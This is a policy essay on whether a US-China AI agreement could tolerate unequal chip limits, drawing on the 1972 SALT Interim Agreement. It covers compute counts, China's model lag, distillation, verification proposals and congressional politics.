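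If such an agreement also stopped the United States from adding chips, China could in principle overtake it. Starting from 10 percent against 72, China would catch up in a little over two years if its stock grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI finds for the growth of new AI capacity worldwide. China could not grow that fast on Huawei's output, so it would need imports, and Washington has begun to allow some. A January 2026 rule could permit exports of up to one million advanced chips to China, according to the Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Three million is still only about a quarter of the present American stock.

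Without an agreement, China is unlikely to take the lead in compute this decade. Europe 2031 assumes China's share will rise to about 15 percent by 2031. A contributor to the online discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030 if it masters the most advanced chipmaking machines while American data centers run short of power. This is a guess, and both conditions are very uncertain, but a ten-year agreement would have to allow for the possibility.

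Cheating is the most immediate way a rival could end up with larger numbers. If both countries accepted the same ceiling and China left some chips out of its declaration, China would have the larger total. The United States would then have to decide how large a hidden stock it could tolerate.

### The case for tolerating a larger count

A country can accept fewer chips on the same condition that applied to launchers in 1972:

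own compute × own efficiency ≥ rival's compute × rival's efficiency.

Suppose that algorithmic efficiency triples every year and that the United States is seven months ahead in algorithms. Its efficiency advantage is then

3^(7/12) ≈ 1.9.

China would need 1.9 times as much compute as the United States to train an equally good model. This estimate assumes a threefold rate and is sensitive to that assumption.

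| Yearly growth in efficiency | Four-month lead | Seven-month lead | Eight-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 3 times | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 5 times | 1.7 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 10 times | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |

A lead of a given length matters more when algorithms improve quickly, so a country that expected very fast progress could tolerate a large Chinese advantage in chips as long as it kept its lead.

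The argument is stronger for hidden chips than for an openly unequal agreement. The American stock is roughly 12 million H100-equivalents, if the United States has 72 percent of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI counts worldwide. With a ceiling of 12 million for each country, a hidden Chinese stock of 660,000 would put China less than 6 percent ahead. With a ceiling of one million, the same hidden stock would give China 66 percent more chips than the United States. At about 730,000, China would have 1.9 times as many, which is the limit. Deep cuts would therefore require a much better count of Chinese chips than a freeze near present levels would.

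China would also find it hard to hide enough new production to change the balance. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. In 1969, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency made the same kind of argument about secret Soviet missiles.

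The leader would also have time to respond, since turning extra chips into a better model takes time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models an agreement to pause AI development. A leader and a follower six months behind both stop improving their AI models, and then the follower secretly starts again. Gan estimates that the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag, because most of its early progress comes from picking up the leader's ideas, and it has fewer left to pick up as it gets closer. The leader keeps its lead if it detects the violation and restarts within those 12 months.

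Gan also finds that monitoring need not be very good to deter cheating. In his example, a 32 percent chance of catching the follower in time is enough, because a follower that gets caught loses the benefits of the agreement and ends up in a race. That percentage depends on the values he assigns to winning, racing and cooperating, which he acknowledges are assumptions. A cautious government might also want better monitoring than deterrence requires, since at that level a follower that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

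### Why the two are hard to separate

Chips help researchers find better algorithms, whereas missile launchers did not help engineers design better warheads. Developers use compute to run experiments, and increasingly to run AI systems that do some of the research. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which a state with more compute can use it to run AI research assistants, whose discoveries improve the next assistants.

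Gan's model gives a rough idea of how quickly this could undo the trade. He assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so four times the compute doubles the speed. If the same rule holds for algorithms, a country with 1.9 times as much compute does research about 38 percent faster. Every month it gains a little over a third of a month on its rival. A seven-month lead would disappear in about 18 months, leaving the United States level in algorithms and still behind in chips.

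More compute for the follower also leaves the leader less time to respond to cheating. When Gan gives the follower as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. In his example, the agreement is worthwhile for both countries only if the leader has at least 6.9 months to respond. Equal compute would therefore rule out the agreement from the start unless monitoring became much cheaper, and a Chinese advantage in compute would make the problem worse.

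Compute remains useful after training. A country with more chips can run more copies of a model, or let each copy work longer on a problem. In *Proving the Negative*, an article on verification in the magazine War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) points out that longer reasoning can add capabilities without a new training run. If two countries had equally good models, the one that could run twice as many copies would still have an advantage.

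The figure of 1.9 is also weak because it is based on the assumption that the United States is seven months ahead in algorithms. The seven months Finke cites is the gap between finished models, and American developers trained theirs with more compute. Attributing the whole gap to algorithms therefore counts the American lead in chips twice, once as chips and once as quality.

The size of the error depends on how much more compute went into the American models. Suppose that each year the compute behind the best models grows 2.5-fold and efficiency triples. Their product then grows 7.5-fold a year, so models seven months apart differ by a factor of 7.5^(7/12), or about 3.2. Dividing 3.2 by the American advantage in training compute gives the part of that difference due to efficiency.

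| American training compute relative to Chinese | American efficiency relative to Chinese | Chinese compute advantage that the American lead could offset |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3.2 | 3.2 times |
| 1.7 times | 1.9 | 1.9 times |
| 3.2 times | 1.0 | None |
| 7.2 times | 0.45 | None; the United States would need 2.2 times as much compute to stay level |

The original answer of 1.9 is right only if American developers used about 1.7 times as much compute as Chinese ones. The last row uses the ratio between the two countries' total stocks of compute, which is probably too high for comparing single models. But 1.7 looks too low. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, at least as much as most estimates of China's total share. OpenAI spreads its compute over many uses, so this doesn't show the ratio for its best model, but it suggests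 that much, and possibly all, of the American lead in models comes from having more chips.

If so, the United States would lose most of its lead by accepting equal compute, even without letting China have more. The calculation may overstate Chinese efficiency, since Chinese developers have probably trained on the outputs of American models and would otherwise have had to do more of the work themselves. It also rests on assumed growth rates. Even so, Nixon could accept fewer launchers without giving up any MIRVs, whereas a president who accepted fewer chips would probably also give up some of the quality of American AI.

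There is no agreed way to convert an advantage in AI quality into an advantage in numbers. Engineers can estimate how much compute an older method would need to match a newer one, but the answer varies with the test. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a small model, matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Its developers did this largely by choosing their data more carefully. The two models are not equal at everything else, so the result does not show that the small model's developers could give up 89 of every 90 chips. Brezhnev and Kissinger had no agreed conversion rate either, but they were bargaining over missiles whose range and payload both sides could observe in flight.

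### What recent proposals say about unequal limits

The proposals of 2025 and 2026 generally avoid the trade. The strictest would limit algorithms as well as compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations and monitor those above 10^22. Any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The thresholds would be the same for every country.

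Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, because a limit on compute alone would soon become ineffective. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the compute they would allow. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a developer could match that model within the limit after about 15 months. Their plan is closer to Smith's "Stop Where We Are" than to the Interim Agreement, because it would restrict improvements in quality instead of relying on them. They acknowledge that it would give up the American lead in AI, but they consider that less dangerous than a race to superintelligence.

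*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario for an agreement between Washington and Beijing, deliberately slows algorithmic progress and gets most of the improvement in AI from more compute. That makes progress easier to monitor, because inspectors can count chips. It also means a country with fewer chips could not expect to make up the difference with better algorithms. Friedman writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan needs governments to declare about 99 percent of the world's AI compute. The undeclared 1 percent would be about a seventieth of what the United States has now, so it would not overturn the balance by itself. Friedman's main objection is that monitoring can reveal a violation but cannot give either state a reason to stay in the agreement as their relative power changes. Jackson had much the same worry about the Interim Agreement.

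Finke is one of the few to ask how the size of the American lead would affect the terms of an agreement. He assumes a single ceiling on the compute that anyone may use for a training run and asks when the parties should raise it. He argues that a larger American lead would let them put more weight on whether the dangers had really fallen and less on whether everyone could verify that they had. This holds only if the leading country cares most about those dangers. He does not propose a higher ceiling for the country that is behind.

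Finke's other terms look much like those of 1972. The agreement would last five years, and a party could withdraw over extraordinary events with four months' notice, compared with six in the Interim Agreement. Finke chose four months because that is the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data center. He was thinking of an outsider that suddenly acquired enough chips to compete, but the same reasoning applies to a member preparing to leave. A seven-month lead would outlast the notice period by only three months, and part of that lead would depend on compute that the ceiling had removed.

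Under Daley's proposal, the United States and China would tell each other in advance about any training run above a certain size and let monitors observe it, but neither would face a limit on what it could train. A future critic like Jackson would therefore have no unequal limits to attack. The benefit would be warning, but only if it came early. Daley notes that if a system finds a secret training run after the developer has copied the finished model, the information comes too late to serve as a warning.

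He also sees a limit to better monitoring. The records that prove a data center is obeying the rules may also show a rival how a laboratory works or how quickly the country could mobilize its chips. Each side would then share less, which would increase doubt about compliance and lead to demands for more access. The United States and the Soviet Union had this problem in 1963, when the Soviets offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests and the Americans asked for seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

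Daley adds that a country with a very large lead might not want even this much. If being first could bring a lasting monopoly, a warning would only help its rival. This complicates the case for tolerance, because a large lead would make it safe to let China have more chips but would also give Washington less reason to sign an agreement. With a small lead, Washington would have more to gain from an agreement but could safely accept less inequality in it.

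Beyond a certain point, extra Soviet warheads would not have stopped the United States from retaliating, and some arms control agreements rested on both sides accepting that they were vulnerable. American officials in 1972 could tell Congress that the force they were keeping was sufficient. Nobody has identified a level of AI capability that would be enough regardless of what a rival had, so an AI negotiator would have trouble making the same claim about a stock of chips.

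Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject limits on AI altogether. They call it a category error to apply methods for counting and capping weapons to a general-purpose technology. They say an AI model largely wrote the section that makes this argument. They expect China to cheat, and want the United States to develop AI as fast as it can while denying China chips and chipmaking equipment. Their claim that nobody could inspect or cap computing time is too strong, given what Epoch AI can estimate from satellite images and company disclosures. Their argument is stronger for the models themselves, which can switch from legal work to designing a cyberattack without any change an inspector could see.

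China would have its own reasons to refuse a trade. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them concludes that rivals will not consider an agreement fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. It bases this on the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Permission to own more chips would be of little use to China if it could not obtain them, and it would see a limit on algorithms much as the Soviet Union saw the American offer of April 1970. The terms most likely to attract China are those that let it catch up in quality, but a lead in quality was supposed to compensate the United States for having fewer chips.

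## Whether an AI lead would last, and whether voters would accept the trade

Critics of the 1972 agreement expected the American lead in warheads to run out, and they did not want Congress to endorse having fewer missiles than the Soviets. An AI agreement that let China own more chips would face both objections. The lead in missile warheads lasted until about 1981, long enough to cover the agreement, but the American lead in AI models is a matter of months.

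### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model that has led the index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The average covers models released up to about the end of 2025, and the individual scores are uncertain. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025, scored 144.6 (margin of error 141.0 to 147.2), and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scored 146.8 (144.5 to 148.8), so the two could be equal.

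Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gives newer figures comparing proprietary models with open-weight ones, whose developers publish the trained parameters (the weights) so that anyone can run them. He measures an open model's lag from the first day a public proprietary model scored as well to the day the open model's weights came out. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind on November 4, 2026. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed and no better open model had appeared.

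The lag depends a lot on when someone measures it. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, notes that companies release models only every few weeks or months, so comparing a Chinese model with the nearest American one above or below it overstates or understates the gap. Scaling01 prefers to draw a smooth curve through each country's scores and measure the distance between the curves.

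Raschka's comparison is also an imperfect measure of the gap between China and the United States. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, about three months more than Kimi. A proprietary Chinese model might be closer to the front than Kimi, and American laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

The US government runs its own tests of AI models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tested the Chinese model on software, science, mathematics and hacking, then looked for the American model with the closest overall result. An earlier CAISI test used nine benchmarks, two of which the developers could not have trained on.

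| Chinese model | American model at the same level | Gap | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | – | about 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | – | 95 days | Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, at release | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days | Raschka |

The table is roughly in order of release, and the gaps get shorter down it, but the last two come from a different set of tests. Raschka's own series shows no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025.

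Chinese models fall further behind American ones on tests that their developers have not seen. On a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 solved 75 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 81 percent. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern across open models, which were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers may tune their models to public tests, or the questions may leak into the training data.

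Two assessments of the AI model Kimi K3 differed widely. In July 2026, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead, after it beat American models in tests of building web pages. Five days later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 took full control of the target in none of 41 tasks involving a real web browser's code, while the best models did so in 20. These results are preliminary and come from only a few tests, but hacking ability matters more to a security agreement than skill at building web pages.

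News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, estimated the gap at 6 percent for June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent. Stanford HAI's index put the best American model 2.7 percent ahead in March, and Stanford HAI called the gap "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). These percentages are compatible with a lag of several months. On the index that Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and the best American model scored 368, a difference of 8 percent, and Kimi was three months behind.

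Most of these measurements are consistent with a lag of three to eight months, though the lag may be longer on private tests and in hacking. The American lead in deployed MIRVs was about four years on land and six at sea.

### How a follower catches up

Published research is the slowest way to catch up, since a developer still has to repeat the work. Often a developer needs to know only that something can be done. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first model trained to reason at length before answering, but it had published little about its method. DeepSeek-R1 came out 130 days later.

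Openly released weights save more work, because a developer can start from someone else's finished model. But American releases no longer help China much. Meta's Llama was close to the frontier in 2024, but by December 2026 the best open weights were Chinese, so a Chinese developer who started from Amazon Ergo would be using a weaker model than the best Chinese ones.

Theft could be the fastest way to close an AI lead, since anyone who copied a private model's weights would have the whole model at once. The known cases are smaller in scale. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions the 2024 indictment of a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

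The main dispute is over distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, is based on a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appealed to companies short of computing power because they could use one expensive question many times.

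American officials describe distillation on a much larger scale. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly got around American restrictions by using shared subscriptions and middlemen called "transfer stations", and switched automatically to another route when one was blocked. The agencies say distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and greatly shortens development.

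A US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Nobody has published a measurement of how good a model like Kimi would be without training on the outputs of American models, which would settle the question. But distillation is unlikely to be the whole explanation because, as AsiaOne notes, it cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

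Kimi K3's poor results in hacking may be an example of that limit. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain them. This is plausible because American companies put safeguards on their public models that block much of this work, and a developer cannot train on answers a model refuses to give. CAISI and its British partner tested the American models with those safeguards switched off.

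### How this differs from the Soviet problem

The Soviets could not pay to use a Minuteman III, so they had to develop their own MIRVs and flight-test them where American sensors could detect the tests. This monitoring did not slow the Soviets down, but it gave Washington some warning before the missiles entered service.

A Chinese developer needs no test range, and Washington may learn how good a model is only when the developer releases it. Distillation is a partial exception, because the developer sends its questions to computers that American companies control, and those companies can look for suspicious accounts and close them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April 2026 that abilities gained through distillation might not last as detection improved, according to Axios. The record so far is mixed, since the distillation campaigns had been going on for well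 over a year by then.

A company can also keep its best model private so that nobody outside can distill it. This protects the lead but gives up the income from selling the model. Unlike the Air Force in 1972, AI companies need income from customers to pay for their next model.

Tighter controls might lengthen the gap, but it could still be short. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind under export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Finke's proposed agreement would last five years, more than six times as long. China would have time to match every American model that existed at signing, and then several generations of successors.

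Catching up with one American model would not necessarily put China level with the United States. MIRVs were a single invention, so the United States permanently lost its monopoly on them once the Soviets had them too. American AI companies, by contrast, have kept releasing better models as Chinese models caught up with their older ones. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, describes open models as in "a state of perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep becoming able to do new and more valuable tasks. The United States may therefore stay ahead for years even if each of its models loses its advantage within months.

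A lead of that kind could support an unequal agreement only if the United States remained free to improve its models and had the chips to do it. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took about 16 times as much compute as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, and about four times as much as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. It calls the figures for GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max speculative. If the estimates are roughly right, they are further evidence that the lead in models depends on the lead in chips.

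### Whether AI research will widen the lead

The best argument that the lead will last is that AI systems are starting to do AI research, so the country with the best models may also improve them fastest. Suppose AI doubles the pace of research at a laboratory with a seven-month lead. Over the next seven months, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in 14. The follower then reaches the level where the leader's research sped up, and its own research speeds up too. It is still seven months behind, but that gap now represents twice as much progress. If the pace keeps rising, the gap in progress keeps growing.

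Whether the lag grows depends mostly on chips, because a laboratory with more of them can run more AI systems that do research. The leader could also use its best system for research without selling access to it, which would prevent rivals from training their own models on its outputs (distillation).

The example assumes that AI speeds up all of the work. A computer can check at once whether a program runs faster, but it takes longer to judge whether a research question was worth asking. If AI helps mainly with work that is easy to check, people will still limit the pace of research, and the leader will gain less.

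The case for letting China have more chips gets no stronger whether or not AI is about to do most AI research. If it is, chips become more valuable, and a country that gave up its advantage in them could quickly lose its lead. If people remain the bottleneck, the lead will probably stay at a few months, too little to make up for a large disadvantage in chips.

### American objections to any limits

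Some American critics oppose any limit on AI, equal or unequal. Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank that specializes in nuclear strategy, give two reasons why China would want an agreement. They say China intends to cheat and knows that American courts would make American companies obey. They also say China is behind in models and chips, so it gains if everyone else slows down.

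The second reason depends on the first. If both countries stopped where they were and complied, the United States would stay ahead. Kissinger noticed the same about Smith's freeze in 1969. China would gain only if it kept improving its AI in secret. Dodge and Hochberg think it would, and cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control.

They cite estimates that Western control over chips, chipmaking tools and the other things they want to deny China could last five to ten years, much longer than the lead in models. But they also describe how poorly the current controls work. Singapore has charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted chips, and Reuters found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking access to such chips through cloud services. A government that cannot track chips well enough for a treaty will also have trouble enforcing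 an export ban, although a leaky ban, unlike a treaty, does not oblige the United States to limit itself.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, takes a milder position. Its paper *AI Dialogue with China*, written shortly before a meeting between President Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, favors talks on shared dangers and a crisis channel like the Cold War hotline. It opposes binding limits because talks can drift into commitments that only one side keeps. It also criticizes both governments for sending the wrong people. China sent diplomats to the earlier talks, and the Treasury secretary is leading the American side of the new ones.

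R Street cites two arms agreements as warnings. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the main naval powers' battleships, and when Japan withdrew in 1934, the other powers had already organized their fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, then secretly built one of the largest germ-weapon programs in history. R Street argues that an AI agreement would face similar problems, because AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage" and a model's parameter count is a poor guide to its ability.

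The naval treaty is a better precedent for unequal limits than R Street's account suggests. It allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and Japan left after the other powers refused to grant it equality. A government can sign an unequal agreement and still fail to maintain domestic support for it. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, so it is evidence of what happens without verification but offers little evidence of how well verification would work for AI.

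People who favor an agreement have several answers to these objections. Compute is a rough equivalent of tonnage, and outsiders can estimate how much a large data center has, as Epoch AI did in Inner Mongolia. Gan argues that monitoring can deter cheating even if most cheating goes undetected. Scher and colleagues would accept the loss of the American lead because they consider a race to superintelligence more dangerous, but their argument will not persuade someone who thinks China is the greater danger. Daley's proposal would have each country announce its large training runs without limiting them. It is the closest to what R Street could accept, although R Street wants any commitments to be voluntary.

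### What Congress would ask for

Jackson asked for equality because the United States had fewer launchers. The United States now has about seven times as much AI compute as China. A common ceiling would easily satisfy his formula, which said only that American forces should not be inferior, but a senator today could object to equality itself.

The 1972 freeze did not make the United States give up any launchers that it had or could soon build. A common ceiling on chips might require it to give up a great many. At one million H100-equivalents for each country, American owners would have to switch off about 11 million of their 12 million, and Chinese owners about 700,000 of their 1.7 million. Those chips belong to private companies, which have shareholders, customers and lobbyists. A ceiling at the present American level would require no cuts at first, but it would let China's stock grow sevenfold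 while the American stock stayed the same. An agreement that allowed China more chips than the United States would have to go further than either of these ceilings.

American policy has mostly been moving the other way. On November 16, 2026, two days before Trump and Xi were due to attend a summit in Shenzhen, Washington said it would further restrict Chinese access to advanced chips, according to AsiaOne. Bills introduced in Congress in 2025 had the same aim. Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act would require chip companies to serve American buyers before Chinese ones, and Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act would require a way to check the location of exported chips. Neither bill dealt with an agreement between the two countries, though location checks would also help inspectors count chips. The senators who support such bills want China to have fewer chips than the United States and would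 be unlikely to accept equal numbers.

The accusations about distillation would make an unequal agreement even harder to defend, because a critic could say that China was both getting more chips and copying American models. Negotiators might try to protect the lead by banning distillation, but at talks in Chengdu in July 2026 Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments.

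A president would also have trouble proving that the American lead was large enough. In 1972 the Pentagon could publish a count of warheads, and even Jackson accepted that the United States had more. No comparable count exists for AI. SPAR Research's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) found a gap of 1.4 to 6.8 percent, depending on the method. An administration could cite the private tests to argue that China was eight months behind, while its opponents could cite Stanford's finding that the gap had closed.

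Voters may care less about unequal limits than senators do. In November 1972, six months after agreeing to fewer launchers than the Soviets, Nixon won 49 of the 50 states. Voters were mostly deciding on other issues, but the unequal missile limits clearly did not keep him from winning. His difficulty was with the Senate. A president who wanted a treaty allowing China more chips than the United States would need votes from both parties, and both have supported keeping advanced chips out of China.
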